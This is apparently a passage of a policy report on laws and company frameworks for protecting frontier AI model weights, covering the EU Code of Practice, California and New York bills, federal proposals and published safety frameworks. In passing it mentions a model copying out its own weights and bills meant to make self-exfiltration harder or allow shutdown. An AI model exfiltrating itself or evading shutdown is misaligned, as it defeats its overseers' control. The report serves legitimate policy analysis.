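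The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the AI Office can let a signatory acting in good faith deliver it up to 15 business days late. In the meantime, the signatory must provide an interim report that explains why the model's risks are acceptable. The interim report doesn't have to include the section on security measures, so a model could be on the market for three weeks before the AI Office learns in detail how the developer protects the weights.

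The public may see very little of this, because a signatory has to publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and can remove anything that would undermine its security or reveal sensitive commercial information. The summary must describe the security measures at a high level, but it is not expressly required to disclose the Security Goal. A signatory doesn't have to publish a summary for a model that is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process.

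CSET criticised these limits for reducing public scrutiny. AI Frontiers was more positive, because several companies had not published any safety framework at the time, so even a summary would be an improvement. Both points are fair, but AI Frontiers says companies "must" publish the summaries, when the duty applies only where publication is necessary.

The state laws, by contrast, require developers to publish a document, but outside Illinois almost nobody can check it against the full text. A developer subject to both systems has to publish an account of its practices under California law and give the AI Office a fuller one. In principle, the AI Office could compare the two and notice if the public version was misleading. It will also hold detailed accounts of weight protection at many of the leading developers, which makes it a worthwhile target for spies.

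Signatories must also report stolen weights. The Code counts the exfiltration of weights as a serious cybersecurity breach, and a signatory must send an initial report within five days of becoming aware of its model's involvement, even if nobody was hurt. The deadline applies to breaches that the model's involvement "led to", which describes a model copying out its own weights better than it describes a theft by someone else. But the glossary defines exfiltration to include transfers by "an unauthorised actor", so the better reading covers both. Larkfield would therefore have to tell the AI Office about a theft by spies who never used the weights, which the three state laws don't require.

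### A Security Goal that leaves out states

Larkfield signs the Code and writes a Security Goal that covers criminal groups and insiders but not states. The Code allows this only if states are not among the "other expected threat actors", and that depends largely on the model.

If Larkfield's model is only slightly better than the best one available for download and gives no serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, a state would gain little by stealing it. The Code requires measures in proportion to the risk, so Larkfield can probably leave states out of its security goal. It would have to reconsider if it planned further training that would make the model much more capable, because the goal must take expected capabilities into account.

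It makes more sense to read "expected" as meaning expected by a reasonable developer than as expected by Larkfield itself, since otherwise the most complacent developer would have the lightest duty. If Larkfield's model could find and exploit flaws in well-defended systems without human help, its goal would probably breach the Code, even if Larkfield sincerely expected no attack by a state. Google DeepMind already accepts that states might want such a model.

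SL5 is still out of reach, so Larkfield can argue more convincingly that nobody could meet a goal covering everything a state can do. But Larkfield could name only states' ordinary operations in its goal and explain in its Model Report what risk remains from their top-priority ones. If that risk is unacceptable, the Code doesn't let Larkfield continue developing, selling or using the model.

However, Larkfield also sets the criteria for what is acceptable. It must justify them to the AI Office and include a safety margin, but it could name states as threats in its security goal and still accept a substantial chance that one of them succeeds. AI Frontiers lists this discretion among the Code's gaps, but acknowledges that regulators would find it hard to set standard thresholds in such a young field.

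### How a RAND level entered the drafts and disappeared

Two earlier drafts did name a RAND level. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) required security "in line with the RAND SL3 benchmark". The drafters said they had specified a level because respondents wanted more concrete measures, and that they expected feedback on their choice.

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (March 2025), by Oliver, Peukert and colleagues, required signatories to meet "at least the RAND SL3 security goal or equivalent" and turned the list of measures into illustrative examples. The drafters made this change in response to complaints that the measures were too prescriptive. It moved the requirement from RAND's list of controls to RAND's definition of the attackers, which is closer to how RAND meant its levels to work.

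| | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND level for all signatories | SL3 benchmark | At least the SL3 goal, or equivalent | None |
| If the developer expects state attackers | Encouraged to adopt SL4 or above | Must implement at least SL4, or equivalent | Must include them in the Security Goal |
| Specific measures | Required | Illustrative | Required, but the developer may substitute equivalents |
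| Unreleased algorithmic insights | Covered | Covered | Not expressly covered |
| Public account of security measures | No more detail than is safe | As much detail as possible, with redactions | A summary, if necessary |

The final Code mentions RAND only as an example of guidance with which a signatory might compare its measures. The drafters' explanation in March concerned the previous change, so it does not explain this one. The chairs' statement on the final chapter, which the Future of Life Institute reprints, refers to "difficult trade-offs" and "challenging legal constraints" but does not discuss the RAND levels. The record therefore does not show why the drafters removed SL3 and SL4.

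The drafters may have had a fairly innocent reason for dropping the SL3 label. Writing RAND's description of the attackers into the glossary fixed its meaning, so RAND could not change a European duty by revising its report. But this doesn't explain the removal of SL4, because the final text neither defines a state attacker nor sets a standard for stopping one. AI Frontiers reports that the US government had pushed back against the Code and that 46 chief executives had asked for a two-year pause in the rules. That pressure may have influenced the drafters, but there is no direct evidence that it led them to remove the RAND levels.

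The deletion of SL4 means that a signatory that expects state attackers no longer has to reach a particular level of protection against them. It still has to defend against them, because the drafters kept the phrase "other expected threat actors".

### Who has signed

The Commission lists 21 signatories to the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains Commitment 6. Neither Meta nor any major Chinese developer is on the list.

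The number of signatories is weak evidence of how many companies are protecting weights under the Code, because the chapter is relevant only to developers of the most advanced models. Its chairs drafted it assuming that 5 to 15 companies would be subject to the systemic-risk duties. They also warned that hundreds of models might pass the 10^25 threshold within a few years, and urged the Commission to keep the duties focused on the frontier.

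### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand information, evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026).

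The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures. They are equal for a developer with a turnover of €500 million, while for one with €10 billion the maximum is €300 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. AI Frontiers nevertheless doubted that the fines would deter developers that already spend far more than they earn. Such a developer may worry more about the power to keep its model off the European market, since that threatens the revenue its investors expect.

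The AI Office has few people for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the enforcement powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). A year earlier, the Code's chairs had called for 100 staff in its safety unit. Checking weight security also takes different skills from checking whether a model is dangerous. In addition, a Model Report can describe an excellent security system that the developer has not fully installed.

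Outsiders can help fill that gap. Companies that build products on another developer's model can complain to the Commission if they think that developer's cybersecurity falls short, and people who work with AI developers can make reports through a separate confidential channel, according to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article also reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post, and that he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively.

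The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* describes them as less simple than their title, "Simple request for information", might suggest. In 2025, Campos doubted that companies would have SL3-like security ready by mid-2026. There is no public sign so far that the AI Office has ordered any developer to improve its weight security, or fined one for failing to.

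## Binding security standards that were proposed and dropped

The California and New York legislatures both passed bills that set a legal standard for protecting frontier models, but both states later settled for requiring developers to describe their protections. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill in 2024. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's in December 2025, only after the legislature agreed to rewrite it.

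### California's SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) would have required "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections" against unauthorised access, misuse and unsafe modification. The protections would have had to suit the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors".

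"Advanced persistent threat" is the security industry's usual term for a skilled group, often working for a state, that breaks into a network and stays there. The bill defined it as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can combine hacking, physical intrusion and deception. This definition would have made it hard for a developer with a dangerous model to argue that it only needed to plan for amateurs. But it doesn't match any one of RAND's attacker classes, and the bill didn't specify how reliably the protections had to work.

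The duty applied before training began, when no weights yet existed. This would have made it harder for a company to finish a dangerous model before its security met the standard. But developers would have had to judge a model's risks before anyone could test it. The bill partly addressed this by requiring developers to reassess their protections every year.

Larkfield, a hypothetical developer, lets approved researchers read its entire weights file. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have argued that this access was unreasonable for a model that gives real help with biological weapons, since RAND had publicly recommended an interface that resists copying. The same access might have been reasonable for a much less dangerous model.

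The bill listed several factors for a court to consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, including how the developer's safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. If security was poor across the industry, this comparison could have made poor security seem reasonable, although the bill said that none of the factors was conclusive.

SB 1047 was also stricter about enforcement than the laws that followed. It required annual independent audits from 2026 and let the attorney general read the unredacted protocol on request. A developer had 72 hours to report a theft of weights that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. The attorney general could ask a court to order better security. A developer could be fined only if a violation caused harm or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety,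 but the fine for a first violation could reach 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. Since the bill covered only models trained with more than $100 million of computing power, that maximum was always above $10 million.

### What New York took out

New York's original RAISE Act was weaker than SB 1047 on security because its security clause required developers to "describe" their protections. The New York Legislature's *A. 6453*, the bill as introduced, required a large developer to implement a written safety and security protocol before deploying a frontier model. The protocol had to describe "reasonable" protections that would "appropriately reduce the risk" of unauthorised access or misuse leading to critical harm, "including by sophisticated actors". According to the law firm Baker McKenzie's *The Big Apple Sends Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education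 Act*, the version that passed in June 2025 kept this clause.

The clause still amounted to a duty to protect. A protocol that accurately described weak security would not have met the definition, so the developer could not lawfully have deployed its model. The developer would also have had to implement the protocol, so the reasonable protections would have had to exist in practice.

The New York Legislature's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) repealed all of this and replaced it with California's later wording. The table compares the two.

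| | Original RAISE Act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Reasonable" protections that "appropriately reduce the risk" | None; the developer describes "in detail" how it handles the topic |
| Kinds of protection | Administrative, technical and physical | "Cybersecurity practices" |
| What they protect | Frontier models in the developer's control | Unreleased model weights |
| Against what | Unauthorised access and misuse | Unauthorised modification or transfer |
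| By whom | "Including by sophisticated actors" | "Internal or external parties" |
| Stolen weights | Reportable if the theft demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Reportable under their own heading only if death or injury results |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

The most important deletions are the word "reasonable" and the requirement that the protections appropriately reduce risk, which would have let the attorney general challenge the quality of a developer's security. Under the replacement, the attorney general can challenge only the description, the developer's compliance with it, and any false statements. Because the replacement also drops "sophisticated actors", a developer can write a complete framework without considering how a nation-state would attack its systems.

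The replacement also narrowed the duty to report stolen weights. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, the original act required developers to report unauthorised disclosure of a model's weights within 72 hours. If spies had copied Larkfield's weights, Larkfield would probably have had to tell the state. Under the replacement, it would have to do so only if someone were hurt.

The replacement is better in a few respects. It explicitly covers insiders and tampering, and it requires a developer to "comply with" its framework as well as implement it.

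### The reasons on record

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 without rejecting binding rules. *SB 53* (2025), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of the bill that replaced SB 1047, quotes Newsom's veto message, in which he wrote that "Safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face severe and enforceable consequences. He objected to a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities" and wanted any framework to keep pace with the technology.

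That is a stronger reason to avoid writing fixed technical details into a statute than to reject the security clause, because what counts as "reasonable" and "appropriate" changes as attackers and models do. The passage from the message doesn't mention weight security.

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group of experts, which published its final report in June 2025. The committee says SB 53 attempts to carry out the group's recommendations through a "light-touch approach that focuses on transparency" and "does not prescribe any particular standards" for developers' plans. The move from setting standards to requiring disclosure was therefore deliberate. The committee added annual audits starting in 2030 to reflect the group's support for third-party assessment, but by September the bill no longer included them.

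The committee's September analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), is the clearest evidence of why the bill became weaker during the summer, because it lists changes made "to address opposition concerns". Besides dropping the audits, legislators cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. In July, any unauthorised copying of weights had counted. The July text had also required developers to describe their practices "in specific detail", while the final text requires them only to describe how they "approach" them.

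The industry groups Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed SB 53. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless the legislature amended it. Anthropic supported it. The committee did not record which opponent asked for which change, so the weaker rule on reporting thefts cannot be attributed to any one of them.

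New York Governor Hochul called the rewrite's changes "clarifications" that would add "standardized criteria to promote transparency" in her signing memo, which is reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. This explains why New York adopted California's list of topics, but not why it deleted a standard of reasonableness, a change that is more than a clarification. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* says Hochul had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its entire text with California's before compromising with its sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores.

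Federal pressure may also have contributed. Eight days before Hochul signed the bill, President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with a "minimally burdensome national standard". Hochul didn't mention the order in her memo.

None of these documents gives a specific reason for dropping the duty to protect weights. Legislators most likely dropped it along with the larger structure it belonged to. Both original bills prohibited developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, and both replacements abandoned that approach entirely. Legislators don't seem to have decided that weight security was unimportant, since they kept it on the list of topics that developers must describe.

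Some companies now want the disclosure requirements that replaced binding standards to become the national rule. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that Congress write the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then override state law, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). This would give OpenAI one set of rules instead of several. Unless Congress added a standard of its own, states could require no more than a description of a developer's security measures.

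### Export rules that covered weights

The federal government once included security requirements for weights in its export controls. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which mainly governed who could buy advanced AI chips. It also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more operations, with exceptions for companies based in the United States and close allies. Companies that wanted standing permission to build large data centres abroad had to meet security standards meant partly to protect any weights stored there.

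The rule was therefore strictest about weights held overseas. It set no general standard for developers that kept their weights in American data centres, which thieves can also attack. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It objected that the rule would burden American companies and offend countries that faced limits on buying chips, but these objections did not concern whether the security standards would have worked.

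The Commerce Department returned to export controls in June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter covering its Mythos and Fable models. Such a letter tells a company that a particular product needs a licence. Mills (2026) reports in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* that researchers had found ways around the models' safeguards, and calls the letter the first direct use of US export controls on model weights. A licence requirement limits where a developer may send its weights but doesn't make them harder to steal.

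### Whether the law should fix a level

SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have required reasonable security without specifying a security level. A law could go further and require a specific level, such as SL3, for any model above a certain capability. The arguments against such a law are stronger for some versions than for others.

Critics of SB 1047 were already arguing that even its looser standard was impossible to meet. *A Major Flaw in SP1047 re APTs and Sophisticated Threat Actors*, a 2024 forum post, said that no network can keep out a patient and dedicated adversary, because software and people can always be exploited. It predicted that an AI company would be blamed for any break-in, while the firms that sold it faulty security software would be protected by their contracts. A commenter replied that the bill punished companies for failing to install appropriate protections,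 not for being hacked.

The commenter was right about the text, and the final version added the word "reasonable", which the clause quoted in the post lacks. The post's main point still limits what a law can demand. RAND says SL5 is not yet possible, so a law that required it now would either go unenforced or stop frontier development altogether, but this is not an objection to requiring SL3.

Technology also changes faster than statutes. A statute could avoid much of this problem by specifying which attackers developers must defend against instead of which controls they must use, or by letting an agency fill in and update the details. But as attackers improve, developers could fall out of compliance without changing anything, so they would need some time to catch up.

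Measurement is a harder problem, because nobody can be sure that a developer has reached a given security level. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission faces a similar problem with power plants. It defines a "design basis threat", a description of the attackers a plant must be able to defeat, and keeps the details secret. It then regularly tests plants by having a trained team stage a mock assault. An AI regulator could likewise define the attackers in confidence and hire people to attempt a theft. Disclosure risks giving spies a guide, and this approach would avoid that.

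The comparison has limits. A nuclear plant changes slowly, and its guards can see an assault coming. An AI company changes its software daily, so the result of a mock attack would soon be out of date. But nuclear regulation divides responsibility sensibly. The commission's rules don't require a plant's owner to defend against an attack by an enemy state, and treat that as the government's job. A law on weights could similarly hold companies to SL3 and require the government to help with anything above it.

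Another objection, raised in the forum post, was that SB 1047's "onerous controls" would give Chinese companies an advantage. This is a serious concern for SL4 and above, but it is much less persuasive for SL3, especially if the requirement applies only to models that would be dangerous if stolen. A Chinese competitor would also gain a considerable advantage by stealing the weights, which the post's comparison omits.

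States are poorly placed to run a system of binding security standards alone, because they have few specialists in computer security and little access to intelligence about foreign attackers. SB 1047 would have created a nine-member Board of Frontier Models, including an expert in the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, but the board's regulations would have dealt mainly with which models the act covered and how auditors should work. An attorney general who sued over poor security would still have had to persuade a judge with the help of hired experts. These limits are a good argument for setting the required level of security federally, but not much of an argument against requiring one at all.

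Finally, companies may learn to pass inspections instead of preventing theft. American defence contractors that handle certain sensitive information have to meet 110 security requirements, and a contractor could meet them all and still lose the information to a skilled attacker. A standard that names the attacker a company must withstand reduces this problem, but it also gives companies less certainty, because they can't check whether a criminal syndicate would fail as directly as they can check whether they have installed encryption.

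There are strong objections to writing a list of controls into a statute and to requiring anything close to SL5. The objections are much weaker to requiring SL3 for the most dangerous models, with a federal agency keeping the details current and testing the results.

### Federal proposals in 2026

A 2024 bill in the US Congress would have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The bill had a section on cybersecurity standards for frontier developers, but it did not pass.

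The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, comes closest of the 2026 bills to creating a duty to protect weights. Like the state laws, it would require a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other things, how it secures "nonpublic model weights". That term is clearer than the states' "unreleased", because weights that customers can use only through an interface are not public.

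Unlike the state laws, the bill would also require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to issue "minimum requirements for frontier AI frameworks" within 180 days. These must address every topic on the list, including weights. The Under Secretary could require every developer to be able to stop a criminal syndicate, or merely to name in its framework the attackers it has in mind. The bill allows either, so the regulations would determine whether developers had a duty to protect their weights.

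Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Under Secretary, to assess whether their safeguards are adequate. An Illinois auditor doesn't have to make that judgement. Safeguards would be adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, including risk from how the developer stores it. A verifier could therefore find Larkfield's readable weights file unacceptable even if Larkfield had described it fully and honestly. But a model with very large benefits might pass despite poor security.

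The bill would treat any theft of weights as a critical safety incident, even if no one was hurt, and require a report within 72 hours. It would fine developers up to $1 million per violation and count each day as a separate violation. A developer that went 100 days without a promised control could owe $100 million.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the use of licensed verifiers because the AI industry's specialists have more expertise and capacity than the government. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes that plan because the bill gives the Under Secretary a long list of regulations to write, including the minimum requirements, but does little to set up an office that could write them. If the regulations came late, developers would still have to publish frameworks after a year, but there would be no minimum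 requirements for their contents.

Representative Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill would stop states from imposing new obligations on transparency, auditing and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. A state law that only required developers to protect their weights doesn't obviously fall into any of those categories, so states might still be able to pass one.

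The other proposals do less for weight security, though some would be strict in other ways:

| Proposal | What it would do | Effect on weight security |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Have the Government Accountability Office audit the measures that protect weights | Information for Congress |
| Secure A.I. Development Act (July) | Make developers give the NSA their weights at least 21 days before release | A duty to hand weights over, which creates another copy to guard |
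| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | Require developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems | Little, since a developer cannot shut down a stolen copy |
| Gottheimer–Lawler bill (September) | Create security standards for AI agents | Indirect, if the standards make it harder for a model to copy itself out |
| NSA security playbook bill | Have the NSA recommend protections for weights | Guidance that companies may ignore |

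The June draft, the US House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act* (2026), would at least lead to an independent audit, which Cybersecurity Dive describes. The US Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner, has the toughest sanction in the table. A developer that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day its model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) and Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026) describe the next two bills in the table, and ExecutiveGov describes the last.

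Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, override state AI laws and let the government block unsafe models (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). A duty of care could bring back something like SB 1047's reasonable protections if it covers how developers store their models as well as how they release them.

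## What companies have published about weight security

Anthropic was the first major developer to publish a framework for California's new law, SB 53, on 19 December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026. Google DeepMind issued the current version of its Frontier Safety Framework in April 2026, and OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The three companies divide their legal and voluntary commitments between documents differently, which affects which of their statements about weights California can enforce.

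### Which document binds the company

Anthropic's legal compliance document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, covers cyberattacks, weapons, sabotage by AI and loss of control, and describes how the company protects model weights. Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Policy, which it says remains voluntary and reflects what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law. The attorney general can fine Anthropic for breaking a promise in the framework. Anthropic can break a promise about weights that appears only in the voluntary policy without violating its duty to follow the framework, but it still may not lie about how it manages catastrophic risk.

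When Anthropic published its compliance framework, it argued that SB 53 would stop developers from quietly abandoning their transparency practices as competition intensified. Two months later, it rewrote its voluntary policy and moved protection against nation-states from its own commitments to its recommendations for the industry. Anthropic announced the change and gave reasons, but SB 53 doesn't require developers to justify changes to voluntary policies.

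OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework is both its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its safety framework under the EU Code. The company also keeps its older Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) calls the foundation for how it manages the most serious risks, including through internal practices that go beyond the law. As at Anthropic, the more ambitious promises are therefore in a document that SB 53 does not clearly oblige the company to follow.

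Google DeepMind has kept a single framework. The framework's overview does not mention California's law, SB 53, although a footnote links to Anthropic's announcement about it. If Google relies on this document to comply, it has to follow all of it. That would bind Google less than it seems, because the security levels are recommendations and Google can accept a lower one if it judges its security adequate.

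### Six questions about the texts

The table compares OpenAI's legal document and Google DeepMind's single framework with Anthropic's voluntary texts, so it does not show how specific Anthropic's legal document is. The Anthropic column draws partly on *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's report on the measures it adopted for Claude Opus 4, and partly on its current policy. The entry on outside checks comes from the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which credits Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits.

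| Question | OpenAI (legal document) | Google DeepMind (single framework) | Anthropic (voluntary texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it name attackers? | Insiders only | Insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, for level 2+ | Non-state groups in 2025; the current policy no longer lists them |
| Does it name a security level? | No | Yes, based on RAND's | Its own ASL-3; roughly SL4 as advice to the industry |
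| Does it list specific controls? | Yes, as current practice | Yes, as examples | Yes, in 2025 |
| Does it tie security to capability? | Not explicitly | Yes | Yes |
| Does it promise an outside check? | Yes | Penetration tests, without specifying who does them | Yes, according to the Future of Life Institute |
| Does it mark redactions? | No | None in the passages on weights | SB 53's rules on redaction don't apply |

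Google DeepMind describes attackers most clearly, saying that Level 2+ is for "insider threats and well-resourced non-state external actors". OpenAI's promise of "appropriate security mitigations" is the vaguest wording, though the list that follows it is fairly concrete.

According to that list, OpenAI encrypts weights in storage and in transit and monitors them continuously. It controls access with measures such as multifactor login, approval by several people and detailed logs. It limits the rate at which staff can use interfaces to the weights, screens employees and contractors, and runs models in isolated environments that restrict outgoing data by default. It also inspects the buildings that house the hardware.

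Some of these statements would be much easier to enforce than others. OpenAI would have trouble defending its statement that it encrypts stored weights if an investigator found an unencrypted copy of a model on a server. The statement about approval by several people is harder to enforce, because OpenAI introduces it with "e.g." and could say that it requires such approval only for some kinds of access. OpenAI also writes that it "may" log when access is granted, so a failure to log wouldn't contradict the statement.

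Readers can't tell from the list which attackers OpenAI could stop. Larkfield, the invented developer, fell short of SL3 because an approved researcher could read the whole weights file. OpenAI limits interface access to authorised staff, but doesn't say whether any of them can read a whole file, or how long the rate limit would delay someone trying to copy it. It calls the list "non-exhaustive", so it may have other controls that it didn't include.

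Google DeepMind's framework identifies the attackers that each level is meant to stop, but not what Google has installed. Level 2+ "may include" measures such as a search of training data for signs of tampering, level 3 may add measures that prevent anyone from getting access alone, and level 4 may isolate the weights and strengthen the data centres. Google may wait until a model reaches a threshold to choose the actual measures, "informed by the threat landscape at that time". Waiting is sensible, since the best defence in two years may not exist yet, but it leaves little for an outsider to check now.

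In April Google DeepMind also introduced a lower set of thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. These have no recommended security level.

### The European origin of the wording

Google DeepMind and OpenAI both use the phrase "hardening interface-access to unreleased model parameters", which is a heading in Appendix 4 of the EU Code. The other headings in OpenAI's list also follow that appendix closely. California's legislature asked only for a description of cybersecurity practices and did not list what to include, so OpenAI seems to have organised its answer around the European list.

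The Code requires OpenAI to write a Security Goal, which identifies the attackers it plans for, but not to publish it. OpenAI left the goal out of its published material, though it is the part of the Code that would help a reader most. If OpenAI has followed the Code, the AI Office knows which attackers the company plans for, but the public knows only that it plans for insiders.

OpenAI's public text also omits some details. Appendix 4 calls for a check at least every six months on who is authorised to use the weights, but OpenAI publicly promises only "regular review".

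### Redactions and outside checks

Neither company redacts anything about weights. OpenAI could have mentioned the rate limit or the number of staff with access and redacted the figures, which would have shown readers that the figures exist. Instead it left them out, which California's wording probably allows. From January 2027, New York will require a framework to describe its topics "in detail", so "regular review" may then be too vague.

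California could also ask for more detail in the frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) list the level of detail among the design choices the state faces at the start. They expect those choices to shape how California manages AI risk for years.

OpenAI makes the more specific promise about outside checks. It cites certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security, and SOC 2 Type II audits, in which an accountant tests whether a company's controls worked over a period of months. A company that left weights on unprotected laptops might well fail these outside audits. But they cover ordinary business security, and a company can pass without anyone having tried to steal a model the way a criminal syndicate would.

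OpenAI also mentions penetration tests and red teaming, in which testers attack the company's systems. These come closer to testing whether the company meets a RAND level. OpenAI doesn't say whether outsiders run the tests, how skilled the testers are, or whether any tester has ever reached the weights.

### Whether OpenAI's legal text is more specific than its voluntary one

OpenAI's legal document gives more detail than the Preparedness Framework about some of the controls on weights, but less about when OpenAI will apply them.

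OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and the legal document both mention multifactor login, outside audits and a round-the-clock incident response team. The framework requires approval by more than one person for changes to critical infrastructure, while the legal document lists such approval among OpenAI's controls on access to the weights themselves.

The legal document sorts models into three tiers of capability, and the top two closely resemble the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework. But the tiers don't appear in the security section. OpenAI describes a "risk-based approach" to security spending and gives one list of controls for all its frontier models.

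The legal document also omits OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model until a suitable security standard exists. In it, OpenAI says it will not deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, and that it may approve continued development where the risk is acceptable. The second statement implies that OpenAI would stop developing a model that was too risky, but it does not promise this or mention theft.

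This matters because the missing promise is the one that demonstrably led OpenAI to slow its work on Astra in August 2026. If OpenAI had carried on, California's attorney general would have found it hard to show that the company had breached the Frontier Governance Framework. The better argument would have been that OpenAI had misled the public about how it manages catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's security section probably covers finished models that have not been deployed, although the introduction leaves some doubt. There, OpenAI writes that its processes for assessing and mitigating risk apply to models it has deployed externally, and "in some cases internally". If this limit also applied to the security section, undeployed models might not be covered, even though SB 53 specifically requires disclosure about their weights. But OpenAI discusses security separately, promises protection for "our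 frontier models" generally, and uses the heading "Protection of unreleased model weights".

OpenAI's lawyers oversee updates to the document, and two boards or their committees review the material ones. The company publishes the changes with its reasons within 30 days, which is SB 53's deadline. OpenAI also promises a corrective plan if an annual review finds that it has not adhered to the EU Code, but it makes no similar promise for SB 53.

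### Microsoft, Meta, xAI and Amazon

In December 2025, just before SB 53 took effect, METR compared the safety policies that 12 companies had published voluntarily. It found that 11 policies discussed weight security but only nine included capability thresholds, so at least two companies wrote about securing weights without saying which capabilities would require stronger security.

METR recorded whether a company covered a topic, not how well. The passages on weight security differ greatly, and Meta's is among the weakest because it promises protection only as far as is commercially practicable. The same phrase in a framework under California's SB 53 would probably satisfy the duty to describe weight security, and the attorney general would find it very difficult to prove a breach of it.

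Meta and xAI have since published fuller frameworks, according to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index.

### How outsiders rate the documents

The most detailed rating is *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025, revised March 2026). It gives twelve developers a percentage score on each of 65 criteria. The criteria cover risk management in general, and weight security is only one part.

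Some of the lowest scores are for independent oversight inside the company. Only Anthropic, which scores 75%, documents in detail a role similar to a dedicated risk executive. G42, Cohere and Microsoft score 25% for mentioning a similar position, and the other eight companies score zero. Seven of the twelve score zero for involving internal auditors. These scores bear on security, though they don't measure it directly, because a company needs people who can delay a profitable model when its weights are poorly protected and who check for leftover copies of the weights, such as one a researcher forgot to delete.

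According to the evaluation, current frameworks are better suited to "internal iteration" on risk management than to holding companies accountable, because their language leaves companies too much discretion and they often postpone specifics until a risk arrives. Google DeepMind's passages on weights have both problems, since they let the company accept a lower security level it considers adequate and choose the controls later. OpenAI's legal document is more specific but still contains a lot of discretionary wording.

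The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from advanced AI, reached a similar conclusion in its July index. It found that companies were publishing and updating fuller frameworks, but that these had "weak teeth" because they sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions. The institute considered Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed but urged the company to reverse changes it had made in the third version of its policy.

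An earlier indicator, the Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025), tried to measure whether companies had done what their frameworks described:

| Company | Rating in November 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published and substantially implemented |
| xAI | Published and substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Published, implementation in progress |
| Google DeepMind | Published, extent of implementation unclear |
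| Meta | Published, extent of implementation unclear |

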